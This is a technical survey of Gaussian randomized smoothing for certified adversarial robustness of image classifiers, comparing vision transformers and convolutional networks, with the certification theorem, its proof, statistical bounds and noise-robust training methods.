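# Certified robustness of vision transformers under Gaussian randomized smoothing, compared with convolutional networks

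## What are smoothed classifiers, vision transformers and convolutional networks?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot alter the label a classifier gives it. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs each copy through a neural network, and returns the most common label. The larger that label's share of the results, the larger the change to the original image that provably cannot alter the answer. The network can be of any design. Early work used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Since 2021 researchers have also used vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

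### Attacks and guarantees

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier misclassify it. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake it for a yield sign. In a digital image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice.

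To say how small a change is, one needs a measure. A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length, holding what the attacker adds to each number. Its Euclidean norm, also written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squares:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

An attacker limited to a fixed Euclidean distance from the original image can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Another common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single value. Gaussian smoothing gives its guarantee in the Euclidean norm.

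Most defences against such attacks are empirical. The most successful, adversarial training, generates adversarial images during training and adds them to the training set. But as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Stronger attacks have broken many defences that initially looked sound. A certified defence provides a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction for a given image, whether the attack is known or not. Before smoothing, certification required analysing the network's internal computations. Exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations, while faster approximate methods either assumed particular architectures or needed extensive reworking for each new one.

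### One image through the vote

Smoothing involves two classifiers. The base classifier f is the network that labels each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε is Gaussian and drawn independently for each value in the image. Its standard deviation σ is the noise level, which is the same for all images. The guarantee applies only to g, so an attacker may still be able to fool f on any single copy.

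The probabilities in this definition can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so they are estimated by sampling. Suppose the input is a photograph of a tabby cat and the noise level is 0.25. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the base classifier first labels 100 noisy copies of the photograph, and the most common label, say "tabby", becomes the candidate. The classifier then labels 100,000 fresh copies. If it labels 99,000 of them "tabby", a standard statistical bound puts the true share at no less than about 98.9%, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. A formula converts that share and the noise level into a certified radius of about 0.57, which means that no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below 0.57 can change the smoothed classifier's answer on this photograph. If only 90,000 copies were labeled "tabby", the radius would be about 0.32. If the lower bound on the share is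 not above one half, the procedure abstains.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The photograph above counts toward certified accuracy at r = 0.5 but not at r = 1. A misclassified image doesn't count at any radius, even if the vote is unanimous.

This differs from accuracy under noise, the share of single noisy images that the base classifier labels correctly, because it also depends on how the correct labels are distributed across images. Two base classifiers could both score 60% under noise of 0.25. If one labels 60% of each image's 100,000 noisy copies correctly, its smoothed version is right about every image, but with a radius of only about 0.06. If the other labels every copy correctly for 60% of the images and no copy correctly for the rest, its smoothed version is right about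 only those images, but each correct answer has a radius of about 0.95, the most that 100,000 samples can certify at this noise level.

Each certificate takes 100,100 passes through the network. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the most scalable certification method, but describes sampling on this scale as impractical for large models that combine images and text.

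The procedure and the theorem behind it assume nothing about the base classifier f, so they apply to both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents smoothing as a way to transform any black-box classifier. Two networks that produce the same counts get the same radii, so architecture can affect the radii only through the labels a network gives to noisy images.

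*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) observes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because an ordinary base classifier is not robust to Gaussian noise. One remedy is noise-augmented training, in which the network learns from noisy images. Another is denoised smoothing, which places a denoiser in front of a classifier and uses the two together as the base classifier.

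### How large the noise and the radius are

The networks discussed here usually take a colour image of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a Euclidean norm of about σ times the square root of that number, or 97. Certified radii are typically between 0.5 and 3. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of 127/255 to a single value, about half its range, or of about 0.33/255 to every value, less than one step of an 8-bit image file. For a radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues give intermediate examples: one pixel changed by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

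| Image size | Values | Noise norm, σ = 0.25 | Noise norm, σ = 0.5 | Noise norm, σ = 1.0 | Radius 0.5 spread over every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 97 | 194 | 388 | 0.33/255 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 14 | 28 | 55 | 2.3/255 |

The noise that protects against a perturbation of size 0.5 has size 97, but it spreads over 150,528 dimensions, so very little of it lies along any one of them. Along the direction of a given perturbation, its standard deviation is σ, whatever the size of the image. At σ = 0.25, a perturbation of 0.5 is therefore two standard deviations of the noise, which is far from negligible.

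The table also shows that the meaning of a radius depends on the image's resolution. At a radius of 0.5, a change spread evenly over the image can be seven times as large per value on a 32×32 image as on a 224×224 one. Higher resolution partly compensates for this because larger images can take more noise per value before their content becomes unrecognizable, and a higher noise level makes larger radii possible.

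### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network (CNN) is built from filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often 3×3. The network applies each filter at every position of the image, using the same weights to compute a weighted sum of the values there. Each result depends only on a small neighbourhood, and if a pattern moves across the image, the response moves with it. Pooling steps shrink the grid of results by replacing each neighbourhood with its largest or average value. Information from distant parts of the image combines only gradually, over many layers, as the grid gets coarser.

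The standard example of a convolutional network is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it. A layer of 7×7 filters and a pooling step first reduce the 224×224 image to a 56×56 grid. Sixteen blocks of three filter layers each then reduce the grid to 7×7. The network averages over that grid to get one vector, and a final linear layer turns it into a score for each class. Each block adds its input to its output, a shortcut that makes very deep networks much easier to train.

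Batch normalization follows each filter layer. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. During training, it rescales each feature using the mean and variance over the current batch of images. At test time, it uses fixed values estimated from the training data, so it becomes a fixed linear map. These values depend on whether the network was trained on noisy or clean images.

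### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies a network design for text to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into square patches, usually of 16×16 pixels. A 224×224 image gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each with 768 values. A learned linear map, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a vector. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch vector, since the later layers would otherwise have no information about order. It then puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The final state of the class token determines the label.

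Between input and label lies a stack of identical blocks, 12 of them in the Base model with its 86 million parameters. The heart of each block is self-attention. From every vector in the sequence the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by a learned linear map. It then takes the inner product of each query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, write this compactly as

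Attention(Q, K, V) = Softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows and d is the length of a query. A small two-layer network then processes each vector separately. Any patch can thus influence any other from the first block onward, which a 3×3 filter does not allow.

The ViT applies layer normalization before each of these steps. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced the method as an alternative to batch normalization. Layer normalization computes the mean and variance from a single input, in both training and testing, so it rescales a noisy image by that image's own statistics, without stored values from other images.

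A ViT has to learn from data much of the spatial structure that is built into a CNN. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, without strong regularization, ViTs trained on about a million images were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images, ViTs matched or outperformed the ResNets. This complicates comparisons of the two architectures, because a ViT from a public repository has often been trained on far more data than the ResNet it is compared with.

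Three later models help separate these influences. DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues, keeps the ViT architecture but trains only on the smaller dataset, with a better training recipe. Its small version, DeiT-S, is the counterpart of ResNet-50. BEiT, from Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), is a ViT that first learns without labels, by predicting a coded description of the roughly 40% of patches hidden from it, and is then fine-tuned on labelled images.

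Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built the convolutional network ConvNeXt by modifying ResNet-50 step by step to resemble a transformer. They gave it a patch-cutting first layer, 7×7 filters and layer normalization, but no attention. Before changing the architecture, they trained the plain ResNet-50 with a transformer's training recipe, which raised its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 78.8%. Part of the apparent advantage of transformers therefore came from how people trained them.

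### The datasets

Nearly all the results concern two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet, in the version used for the competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. A larger collection, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million images in 21,000 classes and is used mostly for pre-training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck" (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10.

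### Where the method came from

Lecuyer and colleagues posted the first version in 2018 and published it in 2019 as PixelDP. They borrowed from differential privacy, a technique that randomizes computations on a database so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of results. If the image is the database and its pixels are the records, the same mathematics limits how far a small perturbation can shift a classifier's average scores. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work at ImageNet scale, with Google's convolutional Inception network, but the radii it could prove were smaller than the true ones. Cohen and colleagues removed this shortfall in 2019 by proving the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise, and they certified a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

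In March 2021, Shao, Shi and colleagues published the first certified results for vision transformers (ViTs), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They put a trained denoiser in front of publicly available ViTs and convolutional networks (CNNs) and smoothed both. The plain transformers reached higher certified accuracy than the CNNs, including ConvNeXt, which was added in a 2022 revision. But the networks had different training recipes, and some were trained on much more data than others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

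## How is a certified radius proved and computed?

If a base classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image "tabby" at a noise level of 0.25, the certified radius is about 0.57. The radius follows from a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019, which limits how much the vote shares can change when the image changes. The theorem assumes the true vote shares are known, but in practice one has only a sample of votes, so the computation also needs a statistical bound.

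### The theorem

Let c_A be the label that the base classifier f gives most often to noisy copies of an image x. Suppose that its share is at least p_A and that no other label has a share above p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then the smoothed classifier g returns c_A for every image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. The radius is therefore the noise level times half the gap between the two leading labels' probabilities, after Φ⁻¹ has converted each to standard deviations.

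Most work uses a shorter form. All the other labels together have a share of at most 1 − p_A, so one can set p_B = 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This one-sided form gives a positive radius only if p_A is above one half. Its radius is close to the general formula's when nearly all the remaining votes go to a single other label, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical. The gap is larger when the remaining votes are spread over several labels. For example, if at σ = 1 the correct label has 45% of the votes and no other label has more than 15%, the general formula gives a radius of 0.46 and the one-sided form gives none.

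### The proof

Adding δ to an image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape. Let X be a random noisy copy of the original image and Y a random noisy copy of the perturbed one:

X ~ N(x, σ²I),  Y ~ N(x + δ, σ²I)

The classifier f returns the label c_A on X with probability at least p_A. The proof requires the lowest probability that c_A could have on Y, over all classifiers that satisfy this bound. If c_A is still the most probable label in that worst case, it is also the most probable label for the actual network.

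The first step compares the two clouds. At any point z in the space of images, the likelihood ratio measures how much more likely Y is than X to land there:

μ_Y(z) / μ_X(z) = exp( (δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² )

The ratio depends on z only through the inner product δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation. It increases steadily in that direction and is constant in every direction perpendicular to it. This reduces the problem for a 224×224 image from 150,528 dimensions to one.

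The next step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The set of images that f labels c_A has a probability of at least p_A under X, and the lemma gives the set of this kind that has the lowest probability under Y. That set consists of the points with the smallest likelihood ratios, added in increasing order until the probability under X reaches p_A. Any other set with the same probability under X must replace some of these points with points that have a higher ratio, which raises its probability under Y.

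Because the ratio rises along δ, the worst-case set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation:

A = { z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖ Φ⁻¹(p_A) }

Along the direction of δ, both X and Y are one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and their centres lie ‖δ‖ apart. The half-space therefore has probability p_A under X, while under Y it has probability

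P(Y ∈ A) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The same argument in mirror image gives the most that any rival label can reach on Y, which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The label c_A still wins as long as its minimum exceeds this maximum. Φ is an increasing function, so the condition is

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ < R.

When σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.943 corresponds to 1.58 standard deviations. A perturbation of size 0.25 shifts the noise distribution by half a standard deviation and can lower the top class's probability to 86% at worst. A perturbation of 0.5 can lower it to 72%. A perturbation of 0.79 can lower it to 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

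*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) contains a second proof of the same radius. The proof shows that Φ⁻¹ of a label's share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. The leading label's value can therefore fall by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and the rival label's value can rise by at most the same amount, so the two cannot become equal while ‖δ‖ is less than R. The proof also covers networks that output a score between 0 and 1 for a label instead of a yes or no.

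The theorem is tight, meaning that one cannot guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues prove this by constructing a worst-case classifier. It returns c_A on the half-space A, the rival label on the opposite half-space, and other labels in between. Its vote shares on the original image are exactly p_A and p_B, but its smoothed version no longer predicts c_A after a perturbation along δ longer than R. Such a classifier exists for every direction, so the region one can guarantee is exactly a Euclidean ball.

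For a particular network, the true radius may still be much larger than the certified one. With a linear classifier for two classes, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. But suppose a classifier on a single number returns "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. With σ = 1, "yes" gets 54% of the votes at zero and a larger share everywhere else, so the certified radius at zero is only 0.1, even though no perturbation of any size changes the smoothed answer.

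### Where the architecture enters

The proof uses the facts that the input noise is Gaussian and that f returns the label c_A with at least a certain probability under that noise. Patch embeddings, self-attention, convolutional filters, normalization layers and any denoiser are all part of f, so they can affect the radius only by changing how often f returns each label under the noise.

Estimating p_A from a sample also requires the votes to be independent, so the label for one noisy copy must not depend on the other copies in the batch. Layer normalization always meets this condition, and batch normalization meets it when it uses its fixed test-time mean and variance.

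Architecture could matter in another way if we knew more about f than its vote shares. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius for base classifiers with a small Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. This constant is hard to bound rigorously. For a 110-layer ResNet trained with noise of 0.25, a gradient search near test images finds a local constant of about 25, while multiplying the layers' constants gives a guaranteed bound of about 3 × 10¹². Because a search can miss the worst point, Delattre and colleagues present the radii they compute from the local constant as estimates, not certificates.

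### From votes to a certificate

Cohen and colleagues call the two-round procedure from the tabby example CERTIFY. It picks the candidate label from n₀ noisy copies and counts the candidate's votes k among n fresh ones. It then uses k to compute p_A, a lower bound on the candidate's true share of the votes that holds with probability at least 1 − α. If p_A is above one half, it returns the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and otherwise it abstains. The usual settings, also used in the example, are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The second round needs fresh copies because the candidate may have won the first round by chance, and reusing those votes would bias the bound upward. The first round can be small because one label usually has most of the votes. If it picks the wrong label, CERTIFY will probably abstain, because that label's true share is at most one half.

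The lower bound p_A is the Clopper–Pearson bound. A share p is plausible if a label with that share would get k or more votes out of n with a probability above α, and the bound is the smallest plausible share. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which proposes a faster substitute for most of the sampling, still describes this bound as the common choice and writes it as a quantile of the Beta distribution:

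p_A = Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1)

Suppose that the candidate gets 9,500 of 10,000 votes, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. The observed share is 0.95. The Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.943, Φ⁻¹(0.943) is about 1.58, and the radius is 0.5 × 1.58 = 0.79. More votes with the same observed share bring the bound closer to 0.95:

| Votes for the candidate | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
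|---|---|---|
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.925 | 0.72 |
| 9,500 of 10,000 | 0.943 | 0.79 |
| 95,000 of 100,000 | 0.948 | 0.81 |
| True share of 0.95, known exactly | 0.950 | 0.82 |

Here, using 100 times as many samples increases the radius by about an eighth. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* gives a general rule for how the number of samples affects the radius. If nearly all images have vote shares above 0.7, the average radius with n samples is about 1 − 1.64z/√n times what unlimited sampling would give, where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The reduction is about 5% with 10,000 samples and under 2% with 100,000. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

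The error probability α applies to each image separately, so a few false certificates could appear in a test on thousands of images. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the measured certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true value. The correction subtracts only about one percentage point for 500 test images at 99.9% confidence, and published results normally omit it.

### The largest radius that sampling allows

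Even a perfect vote gives a finite radius. If the true share were p, all n votes would go to the candidate with probability pⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the Clopper–Pearson bound is therefore the value at which pⁿ = α, or p_A = α^(1/n). The largest radius that the procedure can return is

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001 this gives:

| Samples n | Largest radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
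|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Going from 100,000 samples to a million raises the largest certifiable radius by only about half a σ, and certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples, all assigned the same class. Accepting a higher risk of error, α, helps even less. With 100,000 samples, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.91σ.

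The limit explains the zeros in published tables. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, the ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and 0% at radius 2.0. With 100,000 samples, no image can have a certified radius above 1.91 at this noise level, however good the classifier is. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 falls from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1.0, where the limit is 0.95. At σ = 0.12, it falls from 60% at radius 0.25 to zero at radius 0.5, where the limit is 0.46.

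The same paper's summary table contains an error that violates this limit. It lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, which is impossible with 100,000 samples. The detailed results in the appendix list the 19% under σ = 1.0.

Comparisons between networks also need to account for the number of samples. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.9 can be certified with 100,000 samples but not with 10,000. If one group certified a transformer with 10,000 samples and another certified a convolutional network with 100,000, the transformer would have zero certified accuracy at that radius, however robust it was.

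### The vote share that each radius requires

Turning the one-sided formula around gives the share of votes that a given radius requires:

p = Φ(R/σ)

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.87% | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| 1.0 | out of reach | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | out of reach | 99.87% | 93.3% |
| 2.0 | out of reach | out of reach | 97.7% |
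| 3.0 | out of reach | out of reach | 99.87% |

"Out of reach" marks radii beyond the limit for 100,000 samples at α = 0.001. The percentages apply to the lower bound p_A, so the observed share must be slightly higher.

Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25 is therefore the share of test images for which the base classifier labels at least 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly. Doubling σ to 0.5 lowers the requirement to 84.1%. An image certified at the lower noise level stays certified at this radius if its share of correctly labeled copies drops by less than 13.6 percentage points when the noise doubles.

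The radius also grows far more from gains in the share near 100% than from gains near 50%. At σ = 0.5, raising the share on an image from 50% to 60% adds 0.13 to the radius, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy under noise can therefore differ considerably in certified accuracy at large radii if one makes fewer of the rare mistakes on easy images.

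### Tighter confidence intervals

Researchers have recently sought larger radii from the same votes by improving the statistical step. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound is often more cautious than α requires. With n + 1 possible vote counts, there are only n + 1 possible bounds, so the chance of error cannot be exactly α for every true share. A unanimous vote gives the highest possible bound, α^(1/n), so the bound is never wrong when the true share is above that value. Smoothed classifiers have their largest radii in this region, and the excess caution contributes to the sharp drop at the end of their certified-accuracy curves.

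Voráček's remedy draws one extra random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick a bound between those for neighbouring vote counts. The resulting bound has an error probability of exactly α, and he proves that no other valid bound is tighter. The gain is typically small. When all 100,000 votes agree, a draw of 0.5 raises the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The drawback is that two runs with identical votes can return different radii.

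Confidence sequences give a larger reduction in sampling without changing the radius formula. They are bounds that remain valid however often one checks them during sampling. Often one only wants to know whether an image is certifiable at a fixed radius, and sampling can then stop as soon as the answer is clear. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, deciding this for radius 0.5 took 531 samples per image on average, against 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At radius 2 it took 2,130 against 4,623.

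The other source of waste is assuming that all remaining votes go to one rival class. Bounding p_A and p_B separately avoids this assumption. Voráček divided the error probability α between the two bounds and found that this approach raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 in a CIFAR-10 experiment with σ = 1.

Delattre and colleagues object that splitting α into two halves is invalid when the same votes both identify the two leading labels and measure their shares, because the error probability must then cover every label that could have led. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of classes. On ImageNet this gives a thousand bounds, each with an error probability of one in a million. With 10,000 samples, the largest possible radius falls from 3.20σ to 2.99σ.

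The objection is weaker when separate votes have already fixed the candidate, as in CERTIFY. Voráček argues that the rival with the most votes has at least as many as the true runner-up, so an upper bound based on its count is also high enough for the true runner-up. Two bounds are therefore enough in this case.

Delattre and colleagues' alternative, class partitioning, is safe on either view. The first 100 votes sort the classes into groups: the leader, the runner-up, and one group for all the rest. If that last group has more votes than the runner-up, the procedure moves its largest classes into groups of their own until the remaining classes together have no more votes than the runner-up. The main sample then gives a lower bound for the leader and an upper bound for each other group, and the highest upper bound serves as p_B. The procedure typically forms three to five groups, so it divides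 α by at most about five instead of a thousand. It needs no extra passes through the network.

The experiments used 10,000 samples per image, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. At low noise, where most images have one dominant label, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson method certifies more images than the thousand-way correction. At high noise, where votes are scattered across labels, the correction certifies more. Class partitioning stays close to the better of the two in both cases and beats both at noise levels in between, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It doesn't help when votes are nearly unanimous, because with three groups and 10,000 samples its largest possible radius is 3.16σ, slightly below the one-sided limit. It helps when votes are scattered but the correct label still gets the most, including some cases where that label gets less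 than half of the votes and CERTIFY would abstain.

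## How is a vision transformer trained to classify noisy images directly?

A vision transformer trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones poorly. Shao and colleagues found that a small ViT labelled only 5.0% of noisy ImageNet photographs correctly at a noise level of 0.25, and the ResNets about 6.0%. With so few correct votes, randomized smoothing can certify almost no images. Training the transformer on noisy images solves this without a denoiser, so each vote requires running only one network.

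### Noise-augmented training

In the simplest version, fresh Gaussian noise goes onto each image every time training uses it, and the network learns with the usual cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives the correct label y. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, explain how the loss relates to the vote. Gradient descent cannot work on a count of labels, so training uses the score p_y in its place. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

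log E[p_y(x + ε)] ≥ E[log p_y(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is minus the average cross-entropy over noisy copies. Lowering that loss therefore raises a floor under the correct label's average score.

Fine-tuning on noisy images is enough to give a large transformer good certificates if it has already been trained on clean images. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned BEiT-Large, which has about 305 million parameters and was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) at each noise level. Without any denoiser, it reached a certified accuracy of 82.0% at radius 0, 70.2% at 0.5, 51.8% at 1.0 and 38.4% at 1.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 48.6% at radius 0.5, but it has a twelfth of the parameters and was trained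 on far fewer images.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a ViT on only 10,000 noisy ImageNet images at each of three noise levels. Accuracy on new noisy images rose in every case, and most with the strongest training noise. The study measured only accuracy, not certified robustness.

### Training from scratch

Training a ViT to classify noisy images is harder without pre-training. A ViT has to learn spatial structure from its training images, and noise hides the fine detail it could learn from. Noise may therefore increase a transformer's need for data or pre-training, but there is little direct evidence for this, and most of it comes from small images.

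Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, trained a ViT-Tiny with 4×4-pixel patches from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, using strong augmentation that included random distortions and blends of pairs of images. At σ = 0.2537, the smoothed prediction was correct for 81.6% of test images, compared with 92.9% for the same architecture without noise. This shows that a small transformer can learn from 50,000 noisy images without outside data. The ResNet-110 of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 75% at radius 0 with nearly the same noise, but the difference does not show that the ViT is better, because the ResNet had a lighter training recipe and its abstentions count as errors.

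In a matched comparison in the same paper, Yan and colleagues added noise after the first layer instead of to the pixels. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, a ResNet-50 scored 83.0% on CIFAR-10 and the ViT 70.2%, although the two were less than two points apart without noise. The ViT scored 81.6% with pixel noise, which suggests that much of its deficit comes from where the noise is added, so the 13-point gap does not apply to ordinary smoothing.

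Training can also fail. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a ViT with noise of standard deviation 0.76 added after the patch embedding reached only 19.6% accuracy, the same as always guessing the most common digit. The ResNet-50 reached 85.2%. A second ViT run, with a standard deviation of 0.75, reached 41.9%. Yan and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the gap between these two runs suggests that chance determines whether a ViT learns to do better than constant guessing.

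### Denoising masked autoencoders

The best-documented remedy is to pre-train the transformer on noisy images before it sees any labels. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification*, adapted the masked autoencoder (MAE), a transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches of clean images. Their version, DMAE, must also remove noise:

x → x + η → Mask(x + η) → encoder → h → decoder → x̂

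Here x is the clean image, η is Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, and Mask hides a random 75% of the patches. For a 224×224 image, 49 of the 196 patches remain. The encoder, a standard ViT, processes only these noisy patches, together with their positions, and produces a vector for each (h). The decoder receives those vectors and a learned placeholder for every hidden patch, and it outputs a full image x̂. Training minimizes the mean squared error over all d pixel values:

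(1/d) ‖x̂ − x‖²

The training loss of a DMAE covers all patches, because even the visible ones are noisy and must be denoised, whereas a plain MAE receives the visible patches clean and its loss covers only the hidden ones. The reconstruction with the lowest expected error is the average of all clean images that could have produced the visible noisy patches, weighted by how probable each one is given those patches. To approximate this average, the network has to learn what images typically contain.

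The decoder is small, with eight blocks and vectors of length 512, so that most of this knowledge ends up in the encoder. Wu and colleagues pre-trained a ViT-B encoder (87 million parameters) for 1,100 epochs and a ViT-L encoder (304 million) for 1,600, using the 1.28 million ImageNet training images without their labels. They then replaced the decoder with a linear classification layer and fine-tuned the whole network on complete, noisy, labelled images, for 100 epochs with ViT-B and 50 with ViT-L. They fine-tuned a separate network for each noise level (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0), starting each time from the encoder pre-trained at 0.25.

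To test what the encoder learns before fine-tuning, they froze it and trained only a linear layer on top, a procedure called linear probing. The table gives the certified accuracy on ImageNet for ViT-B:

| Noise level | Radius | MAE | DMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 32.5% | 58.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 13.3% | 45.3% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13.3% | 26.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.6% | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 3.0% | 7.6% |

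The denoising task makes the features more resistant to noise, including noise stronger than any in pre-training. At σ = 1.0, however, the DMAE ViT-B scores only 7.6% with frozen features, compared with 58.0% after fine-tuning, so much of the adaptation to strong noise happens after pre-training.

Longer pre-training helps a little. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B from a checkpoint at 700 epochs of pre-training and from the final one at 1,100. Across the twelve combinations of noise level and radius they tested, certified accuracy was one percentage point higher on average with the final checkpoint. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.5 it rose from 45.3% to 47.8%, while in two combinations it fell slightly.

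Pre-training on images from the target dataset also helps. For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues enlarged the images to 224×224 and fine-tuned the ImageNet-trained encoder on them. Adding 50 epochs of DMAE pre-training on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 64.6% to 67.1%.

### Consistency regularization

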